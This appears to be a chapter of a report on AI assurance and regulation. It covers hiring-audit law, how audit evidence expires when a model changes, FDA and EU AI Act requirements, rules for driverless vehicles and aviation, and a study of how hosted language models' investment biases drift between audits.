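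*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that New York City's rules for auditing hiring software don't specify how the auditor should get access to the algorithm or what evidence to collect. They also leave open whether the audit covers the software alone or the whole hiring decision. Most employers lease the software, so they and their auditors usually can't inspect the vendor's system or training data. Some auditors do more than the law requires. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) describes audits for this law that also examine how the client governs the software and assesses its risks.

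For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for the required documents and found 18 audit reports (5%) and 13 notices to candidates (3%). The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use identical software and only one would need an audit, and each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its use. The researchers use the term "null compliance" to mean that an outsider can't tell a violation from an exemption.

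Nearly all the published ratios were above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but employers with worse results had good reason not to publish them, because a discrimination case could cost far more than a full year of the maximum daily fine, which comes to $547,500.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring software to the city's hotline, and 75% of the calls never reached the right department. City officials had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations in the same audits.

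The city agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviews and demonstrations of the software where appropriate. Its enforcement agency has since gained a new commissioner, more money and more staff, and algorithmic decisions are among its early priorities, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). Tougher enforcement should lead to more published audits, but the law will still have no pass mark, and employers will still be able to decide that it doesn't apply to them.

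### A profession without settled rules

Britain had over 524 companies selling AI assurance in 2024, and they added about £1.01 billion to the economy, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025). The department thought their contribution could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption fell. But independent firms made up a relatively small part of the market.

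In the roadmap, Keir Starmer's government planned to bring together professional bodies and others to write a voluntary code of ethics and a list of the skills an AI auditor needs, with professional certification as a possible later step. It also promised £11 million for new assurance methods. That government has since left office, so the plans may change.

ISO/IEC 42006, an international standard published in 2025, sets requirements for firms that certify how organisations manage AI, though a well-managed organisation can still build an unsafe product. Another standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations, including "sufficient technical access", but people can disagree about what is sufficient. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues were still recommending that the field create an accreditation scheme for auditors of the most advanced AI. They also want a body to supervise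 those auditors, with the power to withdraw accreditation, modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of US public companies.

Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice. They also expect that a customer who relied on a credible audit could use it to show reasonable care if something later went wrong. This would encourage companies to commission audits, but it could also make lenient audits more attractive, because the client would get the same legal benefit with less trouble.

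Audited companies usually pay their auditors, which adds to this problem. The best evidence comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat, where Esther Duflo and colleagues ran an experiment in which some factories kept choosing and paying their own environmental auditors. Other factories were randomly assigned auditors, who were paid a fixed rate from a central fund and subject to spot checks. Auditors under the old system often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. Under the new system they reported more truthfully, and the factories polluted less. The researchers changed several things at once, so the payment method may not explain all of the improvement.

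AI auditors could face similar temptations, and a false report may be harder to expose, because a second inspector can't measure a model's safety the way one can measure a chimney's emissions. Brundage and colleagues call for auditors to disclose their financial ties, for standard contracts that stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor, and for waiting periods before people move between auditing and the industry. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors.

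If forty hospitals used the sepsis model, they could choose one auditor and share the cost. The company would then have to open its records only once, and the auditor's next contract would depend on the hospitals.

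## What happens to the evidence when the model changes

An audit of the sepsis model covers only the version the auditor tested. If the company retrains the model a year later on newer records and sends version 2 to every hospital, each hospital has to work out which evidence depends on something that has changed. Repeating all the work behind each safety case would be slow and might discourage the company from releasing improvements, but keeping all the old evidence would be reckless.

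### What the evidence depends on

Test scores, robustness results, formal proofs and findings about a model's internal computations depend on the model's exact parameters. They no longer apply once the company retrains the model or a hospital fine-tunes it on its own records.

Evidence about the training process covers how the company chose its records, checked the labels and picked the best candidate model. If the company follows the same process again, this evidence gives some reason to expect the new model to be decent, but it doesn't measure that model's performance.

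Evidence about the surrounding system, such as how late laboratory results arrive and how quickly nurses respond, usually still applies, unless the new model gives the nurses more work.

If a hospital opens a cancer ward, its mix of patients changes while the model's parameters stay the same, so their cryptographic hash still matches. The old test report is still accurate for last year's patients, but it no longer supports a claim about this year's. A new version from a supplier can undermine all the evidence at once, because the supplier may have changed the model's design, its inputs and the screen that nurses see.

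### The retrained alarm, item by item

| Evidence for version 1 | What it depends on | What the hospital needs for version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent test (332 of 400 cases caught) | Parameters | A new test on records that the developers haven't seen |
| Choice of alert threshold | Parameters | A new choice, because the same score may now mean a different risk |
| Simulation of a day's alerts | Parameters and surroundings | A new run with version 2's error rates |
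| Four-week trial with alerts switched off | Parameters and surroundings | The old laboratory delays, plus new alert counts from running version 2 on the stored inputs |
| Development log and internal tests | Training process | A log and results for the new training run |
| Two doctors' check of 500 sepsis labels | Training process | The old check, plus a check of the new records |
| Comparison of patients' ages and diagnoses | Training process and surroundings | A new comparison with this year's patients |
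| Hazard log | Surroundings | The old log, after a review of how version 2 might fail differently |
| Timed drills with nurses | Surroundings | The old results, if the number of alerts per shift is similar |

The new labels need a careful check because the alarm has influenced them. If a nurse responds to an alert and a doctor gives antibiotics early, the patient may never develop sepsis, and the alert will look false in the record. A model retrained on enough of these records could learn to associate the warning signs with low risk.

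The testers should also run both versions on the same new patients. Suppose version 1 catches 330 of 400 cases and version 2 catches 338. Version 2 might have caught 20 cases that version 1 missed, and missed 12 that version 1 caught. If the versions were equally good, luck would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five, so the test doesn't establish that version 2 is better. But doctors can now check whether the 12 newly missed patients have something in common, such as being on dialysis.

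### The FDA's change control plans

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges a medical device at one point in time and generally requires a new submission for later changes that it needs to review, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains. Since December 2022, US law has also let a maker get some changes authorised in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that a plan have three parts, which the FDA kept when it reissued the guidance in August 2025:

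- The description of modifications lists each planned change and what it should achieve. It also specifies how often the maker expects to update the device, and whether all customers will get the same update.
- The modification protocol covers data collection, retraining, testing and release, with pass marks fixed in advance.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together.

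A change needs no new submission if the plan includes it and the maker follows the protocol. Suitable changes include retraining on more data of the same kind, accepting readings from another make of equipment, and improving performance for a subgroup of patients the device already covers. The device must keep its intended use, so the sepsis company could plan yearly retraining but probably not a move to children's wards. If a new version fails its tests and the maker can't trace the failure to something outside the plan, the maker should record the failure and not release that version.

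One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is an intensive-care alarm that detects when a patient becomes unstable. The maker plans to retrain it to give fewer false alarms while keeping its detection rate within a stated margin of the original's. A version that meets both conditions can be released without a new submission, with updated labelling. In a variation, the retrained model turns out to predict instability before it begins, and the maker wants to advertise this. That requires a new submission because the plan included no method for testing predictions.

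The FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the latest one. Without the comparison to the original, a device could get steadily worse. If the sepsis model's detection rate were allowed to fall by up to two percentage points with each update, five updates could all pass and together lower it from 83% to 73%. The FDA also wants manufacturers who reuse test data to explain how they will keep developers from fitting the model to that data.

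Makers have begun to use these plans. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, a device that helps diagnose a scarring lung disease. The updated model had to meet the original's sensitivity and specificity targets, and its makers had to check that it did no worse than the previous version in patient subgroups.

But only 43 of the 794 AI-enabled devices (5.4%) that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 had an authorised predetermined change control plan, according to Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues' *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026), as reported in Eglovitch's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (2026). Dabek and colleagues called this a possible missed opportunity and suggested that unidentified barriers remain. Some makers may also have no updates in mind, or may not know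 far enough ahead what they will want to change.

*Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* examined 34 radiology devices with such plans and found that none of the public summaries stated how much drift would trigger retraining. The makers may have given these triggers to the FDA, which asks about them, but a hospital would have to get them from the maker.

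### Substantial modification in the EU

Under Article 43 of the EU's AI Act, a high-risk system must undergo a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", even if only its current user will keep using it. Recital 128, in the Act's explanatory preamble, describes this as a change of intended purpose or a change that may affect the system's compliance with the Act, which could include a new operating system.

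The Act exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and included in the first assessment. Article 43 refers to systems that continue to learn after sale, whereas the sepsis model changes only when the company retrains it. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* reads the exemption more broadly, to cover any anticipated modification that the provider defined and documented at the start. It also points out that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the documentation must be. A company that wrote only "we will retrain the model periodically" couldn't be sure that its updates were exempt. Until there is clearer guidance, a plan as detailed as the FDA recommends would probably be the safest choice in Europe too.

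If a hospital fine-tuned the alarm on its own records and the change counted as a substantial modification, the hospital would take on the provider's legal duties for the modified system.

### When the provider can change the model

The sepsis company decides when to retrain its model, and a hospital that runs its own copy can at least check which version it has. An organisation that uses a language model over the internet addresses its requests to a model name, and the provider decides which version answers them. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) tests how long an audit of such a model stays accurate.

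The study, published in November, used language models from five providers to screen startups for an imaginary investment fund. Each model read a pitch and a founder's profile, then decided whether to invest and how much. The founders differed only in gender, origin and university. Facchini ran the audit in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, sending 248,400 requests in total.

A year after the first audit, two of its four models had been retired and one was no longer available through the same service. Only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available under its old name. Given identical prompts, it favoured founders from elite universities by €12,966 on average, down from €16,950. Taken together, its nine measured biases had changed by more than chance would readily explain (p = 0.005), though no single change was clear under the strictest test.

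The preference for elite universities persisted, appearing in all 16 runs of the standard pitch across every provider, but its size and form varied. When DeepSeek's original model funded a startup, it gave elite founders €30,435 more than others, and its successor gave them €9,403 more. Meanwhile, the gap in how often the two groups got any money grew from 7 to 33 percentage points. An auditor who checked only the amounts would have missed this and reported an improvement.

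Facchini also read the providers' documents and found no contract that guaranteed a stable model or advance notice of changes. Stated notice periods ranged from none to six months. In the two cases where Facchini could compare the policy with what happened, the provider had promised six months and gave three.

The study gives better evidence of how quickly audited models disappear than of why GPT-4.1 changed. Facchini didn't record which model answered in 2025, repeated each 2026 run only once, and developed most of the hypotheses after seeing the first two rounds of data. Ordinary variation between runs could therefore explain some of the differences.

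Facchini proposes two ways to make audit evidence last. One is to audit a whole class of models by testing for the same property across a provider's successive versions. If these audits found a recurring bias, an organisation would have good reason to expect it in the next version and to test for it, much as a hazard log does for known hazards. The audits wouldn't show that the next version's bias is below a limit, because the size of the bias changes between versions.

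The other approach is to give the organisation more control over the model it relies on. Providers would have to give notice of changes, keep fixed versions stable and name the model that produced each response. A change would then trigger a new audit, whereas New York City's hiring law lets employers rely on an audit for a year. These measures might still miss a change. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 showed a larger preference for elite founders after five weeks, although the model name in its responses stayed the same. Facchini can't tell whether this was a real change or noise. An organisation could look for such changes by sending the model the same test cases every week.

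### Safety cases that reopen

In 2015 Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli proposed dynamic safety cases, which engineers keep up to date with data from the system in use. In 2024 Carmen Cârlan and colleagues adapted the idea to advanced general-purpose models. The engineers attach monitoring data to a claim and set a threshold. If the data cross it, software marks the claim as open, along with every claim that depends on it, and alerts the person responsible. For the sepsis alarm, the thresholds might be:

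| Claim | Monitoring data | Threshold that reopens the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The model receives results as promptly as it did in the tests | Laboratory delays | Any result more than four hours late |
| Nurses can cope with the false alerts | False alerts per day | More than 36 on three days in a week |
| The test records represent current patients | Ages and diagnoses | Share of patients aged eighty or older rises by a third |
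| The model catches at least 80% of cases | Missed cases | Detection rate below 77% over three months |

The last threshold is set below 80% because small samples vary. The hospital sees about 90 cases of sepsis a month. A model that still caught 83% in the long run would fall below 80% in about 18% of months, so a manager who suspended the alarm after every such month would do so unnecessarily about twice a year. Over three months, with about 270 cases, the same model would fall below 77% less than 1% of the time. If its true rate had dropped to 75%, the rule would detect the drop about three-quarters of the time.

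Over those three months, though, a model that had dropped to 75% would miss about 22 more patients than one that still caught 83%, so the hospital also needs measures that don't depend on a final diagnosis. Tracking laboratory delays, for example, can reveal a problem within a day.

An open claim need not stop the alarm if the hospital can add a temporary safeguard, such as more frequent observation rounds. But the whole safety case should expire, and the hospital should stop relying on the alarm, if any of these things happens:

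- Someone changes the parameters, the input code or the threshold without the required tests.
- Nobody can establish which version is running.
- Staff start using the alarm for patients outside its stated operating context.
- Monitoring data stop arriving, since missing data could otherwise pass for an absence of problems.
- A serious defeater remains unresolved after an agreed time.
- A fixed date passes, such as one year after the last full review.

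The fixed date guards against changes that nobody thought to monitor. Missing it would mean losing the alarm's timely warning of about 17 cases a week, so the hospital should start the review well before then. It should also keep the previous version ready to reinstall. If version 2 fails, going back to version 1 makes the old test results relevant again, as long as the patients and the laboratory haven't changed in the meantime.

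## Rules for vehicles, medical devices, aircraft and other high-risk systems

So far, the company and the hospital have decided for themselves what evidence the sepsis alarm needs and when that evidence expires. In a regulated setting, the law sets some of these requirements. Outside banking, where guidance such as SR 26-2 focuses on the model, regulators mostly approve a product for a stated use, and the trained model is one part of that product. They differ much more in what evidence they require and who judges it.

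### What the EU's AI Act demands

Most of the AI Act's high-risk duties fall on the provider, the organisation that develops an AI system (or has it developed) and puts its name on it. For the sepsis alarm, the provider is the company, and the hospital is a "deployer" with lighter duties, such as following the instructions and assigning competent people to oversee the system.

*Article 9*, in the European Commission's online edition of the amended Act, requires the provider to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. The provider must reduce these risks through design as far as technically feasible. The remaining risk, both from each hazard and from the system as a whole, must be "judged to be acceptable". The provider must also test the system against measures and probabilistic thresholds chosen in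 advance.

The Act sets no thresholds, so the company could choose the 80% detection rate it agreed with the hospital. Article 9 also does not specify who judges the remaining risk. In practice the provider judges it first, and an outside assessor, if there is one, may disagree. The duty covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information. A shortage of nurses at night is largely the hospital's responsibility, although the company can tell the hospital how many alerts to expect.

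The provider then needs a technical file. Most of the contents listed in the European Commission's *Annex IV* are descriptions, such as the system's version, its hardware, the origin of its training data, and signed and dated test reports. The provider must also explain the rationale and assumptions behind its main design choices and why its performance measures suit the system. The sepsis company would therefore have to report that the model caught 83% of cases and explain why it counts alerts given at least two hours before onset.

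According to the European Commission's *Article 11*, the file must demonstrate that the system complies with the Act's requirements. The file therefore resembles a safety case whose top claim is compliance rather than safety. A reader who accepts that the alarm complies still needs a reason to think a compliant alarm is safe. *The need for systematic approaches in risk assessment of safety-critical AI-applications* (Wolny, Vock and colleagues, 2025) found no such reason in the AI Act or the EU's Machinery Regulation. Neither law explains why its list of requirements should be complete.

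*The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation* (Locherer, Kordovan et al., 2026) proposes that providers supply the argument themselves. An assessor could then examine each claim and its evidence separately, without retesting the whole system. Current law allows this, and it might speed up the assessment, but a provider can also meet the requirements of Annex IV by submitting only the listed items.

The provider must also have a quality management system, with written procedures for design, testing, data, incidents and staff responsibilities, and must follow a plan for monitoring the system in use. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, dropped plans for a compulsory template for this monitoring plan. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance that includes a voluntary template.

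### Who checks a high-risk system in Europe

Most providers of systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses will check their own compliance. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants, for example, will compile the file, compare it with the requirements and sign a declaration. No outside body has to read the file first, though authorities can demand it later. New York City's hiring law requires much less evidence, but an independent auditor has to produce it.

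Biometric systems, such as face recognition, are an exception. Their providers may assess their own systems only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications. Otherwise they need an assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a national authority.

Products that already fall under EU safety laws follow the procedure in those laws, with the AI Act's requirements added. The sepsis alarm would probably need assessment by a notified body, because EU medical device law places most software that informs diagnosis or treatment above the lowest risk class.

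Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, a notified body examines the technical file and, where relevant, gets full access to the training, validation and test data. It can ask the provider for more tests, and if it isn't satisfied with the provider's tests, it must carry out adequate ones itself. The body can request the trained model and its parameters only if it gives reasons and all other reasonable means have proved insufficient. If the training data don't meet the requirements, the provider must retrain the system before applying again.

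This order suits the sepsis alarm because its laboratory delay would show up in the data. But it would be less suitable for a claim about a model's internal computations, because an assessor would have to show that everything else had failed before starting the work most likely to help.

### Later dates and missing standards

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The European Union postponed the duties for listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

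A provider that has lawfully sold or put into service at least one unit before the relevant date can also keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new duties, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. The sepsis company could sell its first European copy in July 2028 and supply the same design to other hospitals for years afterwards. Medical-device law would still apply, but the company would have a reason to put off improvements that might count as a significant change. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030.

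Many of the details are supposed to come from harmonised standards, technical standards whose references the Commission publishes in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows one is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. In July, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), from the European standards bodies CEN-CENELEC, announced the first standard written to support the Act. The standard became harmonised on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

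EN 18286 covers only quality management, so a provider that follows it still has no harmonised standard for risk management, data, human oversight or accuracy. The cybersecurity standard was due for publication in January 2027, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists 18 published documents from the responsible committee and 35 in development, though not all of these are meant to become harmonised standards.

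The missing standards affect who assesses a product. Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid an outside assessment by following harmonised standards. If the product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer may do this only if it has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the AI Act's technical requirements. EN 18286 covers none of those requirements because it deals with quality management, which belongs to a different part of the Act. If the missing standards aren't available by August 2028, manufacturers that could otherwise have assessed themselves will need notified bodies, which may be in short supply. As a stopgap, bodies already notified under product laws may assess AI systems if they have shown certain competences, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

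There is also some concern about how the standards bodies work. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman asked the Commission to be more open about how EU standards for AI are developed (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Openness matters more here than for ordinary technical standards, because the committees will decide much of what "accurate" and "robust" mean in law.

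The Omnibus also largely exempted machinery from direct application of the Act. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. In December 2025 it proposed a similar change for medical devices in a separate reform. These changes could spare manufacturers a lot of duplicated paperwork, but protection will then depend on how closely the Commission reproduces the Act's requirements.

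### Safety cases for driverless vehicles

Vehicle regulators have gone further towards requiring a safety argument. On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first international rules for fully driverless vehicles, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). One version, UN Regulation No. 185, is for countries that approve each type of vehicle before sale and recognise one another's approvals. The other, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

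According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary in a database of vehicle rules, the manufacturer must run a safety management system; test the driving system in simulation, on a track and on real roads; write a safety case showing that the system can safely perform the whole driving task; and monitor and report on its vehicles after release. GlobalAutoRegs' record of the negotiations says the drafts relied more on the management system, safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass marks. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's note, points out that the draft set no single performance figure for vehicles to meet.

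It is reasonable not to rely on a fixed test course, because one would cover few of the situations a car meets, and manufacturers could tune their cars to it. But this makes the authority's job harder. Suppose a manufacturer claims that its driverless taxi can pass roadworks safely, and supports the claim with 200,000 simulated runs, 300 runs on a track and 5,000 encounters on public roads, all without a serious failure. Even if the road encounters were independent and typical, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 6 in 10,000. The claim therefore depends heavily on the simulator, and the authority has to judge whether the simulator is realistic, including whether simulated workers step out from behind lorries as real ones might.

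GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises draft guidance on the UN rules. The guidance covers the credibility of simulations and "confirmatory testing", in which assessors check some of the results themselves. An authority with enough staff could choose the runs that look most doubtful, but one with too few might only be able to confirm that the manufacturer has written the required documents.

The FIA, the international motoring federation, welcomed the rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) but warned against treating them as definitive validation of the technology. The duty to monitor is important for the same reason. Kalra and Paddock's calculations showed that a manufacturer can't drive enough miles before release to prove that its cars are safe.

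### What UL 4600 asks for

Manufacturers that have to write such a safety case can find detailed guidance in UL 4600, a voluntary standard for autonomous products first published in the United States in 2020. It lists topics that a safety case has to address, including hazards, machine learning, the behaviour of other road users, maintenance and sensor failure. It does not set a maximum crash rate or prescribe a particular test.

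Each item on the list has a grade. A manufacturer must address every mandatory item. It can leave out a required item only if the item can't apply to its product, and a highly recommended item only if it gives a good reason. Recommended items are optional. An independent assessor then checks whether the safety case covers what it should and whether the evidence supports the claims.

UL 4600 uses a list to catch omissions in a safety case's argument, including hazards its writers overlooked. The list covers only what the list's own authors thought of, but they could draw on experience from many projects. Wolny and colleagues caution that following such guidance can't guarantee a strong argument or acceptance by a notified body.

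The standard also calls for safety performance indicators, which show whether a claim in the safety case still holds. Locherer and colleagues give the example of an indicator that checks whether a detector has missed the same person in five successive frames. A detector could score 99.5% on an ordinary measure, such as the share of people it finds in individual frames, and still fail this check, because its errors might all come from one person it never detects.

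### Britain and the United States

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can drive itself safely and legally in stated places and conditions. Ministers must publish safety principles that aim to make these vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to make roads safer overall. Waymo's record suggests that a good system can be safer than the average human driver, but the British standard is higher because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones.

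Under the Act, each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or the software developer, which is responsible for how it drives. A person in the driving seat is generally immune from prosecution for the way the vehicle drives itself. The entity commits an offence if it gives the authorities false safety information or withholds information they need, and a senior manager can also be liable. The Nimrod case, in which a manufacturer gave its customer the misleading impression that its work was finished, shows why such an offence could be useful.

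The Act doesn't itself require a safety case, but the detailed regulations can. The Law Commissions, whose 2022 report led to the Act, recommended that applicants submit one. The government planned to have the full scheme in force in the second half of 2027, with pilots of passenger services before then.

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal standards, which deal mainly with equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags. The standards include no test of how well a car drives itself, and no federal authority has to approve an automated driving system before it carries passengers. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate and order recalls after something goes wrong.

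In January 2025 NHTSA proposed a voluntary programme, AV STEP, that would use independent assessments of companies' safety cases and management systems. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in early 2026, would make safety cases compulsory. California requires permits to test and run driverless cars, and in 2025 its motor vehicle department proposed that applicants submit a safety case.

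NHTSA also takes part in the UN work. In October 2026 it submitted a paper that listed "Safety Case" as a potential chapter, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). But a country that votes for a Global Technical Regulation commits only to considering the rule through its own procedures, so the UN rules don't yet bind American manufacturers at home.

### How the FDA reviews a device

The FDA reviews a medical device for a stated intended use. The evidence it wants depends mainly on the route:

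- A maker that follows the 510(k) route must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market. Most AI devices have taken this route.
- A maker of a new type of device with low or moderate risk can use the De Novo route, in which the FDA decides what controls would make devices of that type reasonably safe and effective.
- A maker of a high-risk device generally needs premarket approval, which usually requires clinical studies.

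Under the 510(k) route, the FDA can clear a sepsis alarm if it has the same intended use as an earlier one, raises no different questions of safety and performs about as well. Nobody has to argue from scratch that either alarm is acceptably safe on a particular ward. This saves much repeated work when the earlier device is good, but a weak device can become the benchmark for later ones.

In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on what to submit for a device that contains AI. Under the draft, a submission should include a description of the model, the sources of its data, evidence that the test data are independent of the training data, results for patient subgroups, an account of how clinicians will use the output, and plans for monitoring. FDA reviewers can ask questions about any of this and refuse to authorise the device. They examine the trained model closely, but as part of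 a device, and later changes to it follow the change-control rules already described.

After many failures of infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a patient's bloodstream, the FDA recommended in 2014 that their makers submit a safety assurance case with claims, arguments and evidence. It could ask the same of companies that make AI devices without inventing a new method. But reviewing safety cases takes time, and the FDA now authorises hundreds of AI devices a year.

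US law exempts some clinical decision-support tools from needing FDA authorisation, provided that clinicians can independently review the basis for each recommendation. Companies and regulators have long disagreed about where this exemption ends. In April 2024 the FDA authorised Sepsis ImmunoScore, an AI tool that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, through the De Novo route. Hospitals had adopted Epic's first sepsis model without FDA authorisation. A patient's protection from a bad sepsis model could therefore depend on which product the hospital had bought.

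### Two safety cases for each hospital system

England's health service requires a safety case from the supplier of a health IT system and another from the hospital that uses it. The two NHS standards, DCB0129 for suppliers and DCB0160 for health organisations, have much the same structure. Each organisation appoints a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician trained in risk management. The organisation keeps a log of hazards, rates the severity and likelihood of each, records what it has done about them, and explains in a clinical safety case report why the remaining risk is acceptable.

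For the sepsis alarm, the company's report would cover hazards such as a late laboratory result or a model that does badly for older patients. The hospital would start from that report and add its own hazards. It would have to consider its alert threshold, how many false alerts its nurses can handle, and what happens when the phones fail. If the company's report assumes that results arrive within an hour but the hospital's take four, the hospital could notice the conflict while adding to the report.

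This is close to the division of responsibility that the Epic case suggested, but it has two serious weaknesses. First, the standards predate the spread of machine learning in hospitals and contain no detailed requirements for training data or independent test sets, so a supplier needs a method such as AMLAS to fill in that part of the argument.

The other weakness is that no regulator has to approve either safety case before the system goes live, although the medical-device rules may separately require approval of the product. The clinical safety officer judges the safety case instead, and works for the organisation that wants to sell or install the system. A conscientious officer with enough seniority can stop a bad project, but one with little time and standing may end up signing what others have written.

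### Utah's prescribing pilot

Utah is trying a different approach, in which human review loosens as a system gains experience. A state-approved pilot that began on 5 October 2026 lets an AI system from Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments.

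A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the system's decisions after it makes them for the next 400, and checks a weekly sample from then on. Utah had already let another company's AI renew nearly 200 common medicines, but a renewal follows a doctor's earlier decision.

If the physicians find nothing wrong in the first 100 prescriptions, the 95% upper limit on the rate of bad ones is about 3%, and after 500 it is about 0.6%. This would be poor evidence for a drug that can kill, but it may be enough for a cream that usually causes nothing worse than irritated skin. If the system made a particular dangerous mistake with one patient in 1,000, there would still be about a 61% chance that it never happened among the first 500.

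The stages differ in the kind of protection they provide as well as the amount. A physician who approves a prescription in advance can stop a mistake, whereas one who reviews it later can only find it, perhaps after the patient has started treatment. Moving from one stage to the next should therefore depend on how many decisions the physicians changed, and why, as well as on the number of patients. Physicians' agreement with the AI is an imperfect measure, because both may miss something the patient never mentioned.

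The pilot resembles Bloomfield and Rushby's proposal to approve a system in stages, which depends on a justified starting belief that the system is safe. In Utah, the short list of treatments and the early reviews reduce the reliance on that belief by limiting the harm if it is wrong.

### Learning assurance in aviation

No feasible test could demonstrate the reliability an aircraft needs, so aviation regulators depend heavily on evidence about how engineers developed a system. For conventional software, engineers write requirements, turn them into a design and then code, and check each level against the one above. They draw this process as a V, with development down the left side and testing up the right.

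A trained model breaks this chain. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) responded with "learning assurance", a set of planned activities meant to show that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the model works well enough on new inputs. EASA draws the process as a W, or two Vs side by side.

For a camera system that finds the runway as an aircraft comes in to land, the team starts with requirements for the component and defines its operating conditions, including the range of runways, weather, light and approach angles. It collects images that cover those conditions, checks the labels, and keeps separate sets for training, validation and testing. It then chooses a type of model and a training method, trains the model and verifies it on independent data, which is the middle peak of the W.

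The second V begins when engineers convert the model to run on the aircraft's computer. The team has to verify the converted model again before building it into the system, as in the last stage of AMLAS. Finally, the team checks the result against the original requirements and independently confirms that the work on the data and the training was sound.

EASA also wants applicants to estimate how far performance in service could fall short of performance in tests. One simple limit applies if the $n$ test images are independent and come from the same conditions as those in service. With 95% confidence, the true error rate exceeds the measured one by no more than:

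$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{2n}}$$

For 10,000 images, this is about 1.2 percentage points. The team could get a tighter limit if it measured very few errors, but not one close to one failure in a billion hours. The runway finder would also need safeguards elsewhere in the aircraft, such as a comparison with satellite navigation and a pilot who can abandon the landing.

Learning assurance examines both the training process and the trained model. Evidence from the process may reveal a gap in the training data that the test set shares, such as a lack of images of snow-covered runways. Tests of the model can reveal that a training run went badly. A developer has to pay for both kinds of evidence and can't easily apply the method to a general-purpose model that someone else trained on data the developer has never seen.

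Most of the European aviation material on AI is still guidance. EASA's second concept paper, issued in 2024, covers AI that assists people or works in a team with them. In November 2025, EASA proposed more formal specifications. The AI Act applies to aircraft mainly through aviation law. The European Union amended that law in 2026 so that the Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes a wider range of aviation rules.

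### Which regimes ask for an argument

A list of required evidence is quicker to check than an argument, and an assessor can easily notice when something is missing, but an argument can address a danger that the list doesn't cover. Who makes the decision may matter just as much. The NHS asks for a full argument but lets the organisations that want the system accept it themselves, while the FDA asks mainly for listed evidence but employs reviewers who can reject an application.

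| Regime | What it covers | Argument or listed items | Who judges | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, listed uses | AI system for its intended purpose | Listed items, some with reasons | Usually the provider | High-risk duties start on 2 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, regulated products | Product containing the AI system | Listed items, some with reasons | A notified body in many cases | High-risk duties start on 2 August 2028; machinery now follows its own law |
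| UN Regulation No. 185 | Type of vehicle with its driving system | Argument, with tests and monitoring | National approval authority | Adopted in June 2026 |
| UL 4600 | Autonomous product | Argument that must cover listed topics | Independent assessor | Voluntary |
| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act | Vehicle in stated places and conditions | Legal test of safe driving; detailed rules can require an argument | Government | Law since 2024; full scheme planned for 2027 |
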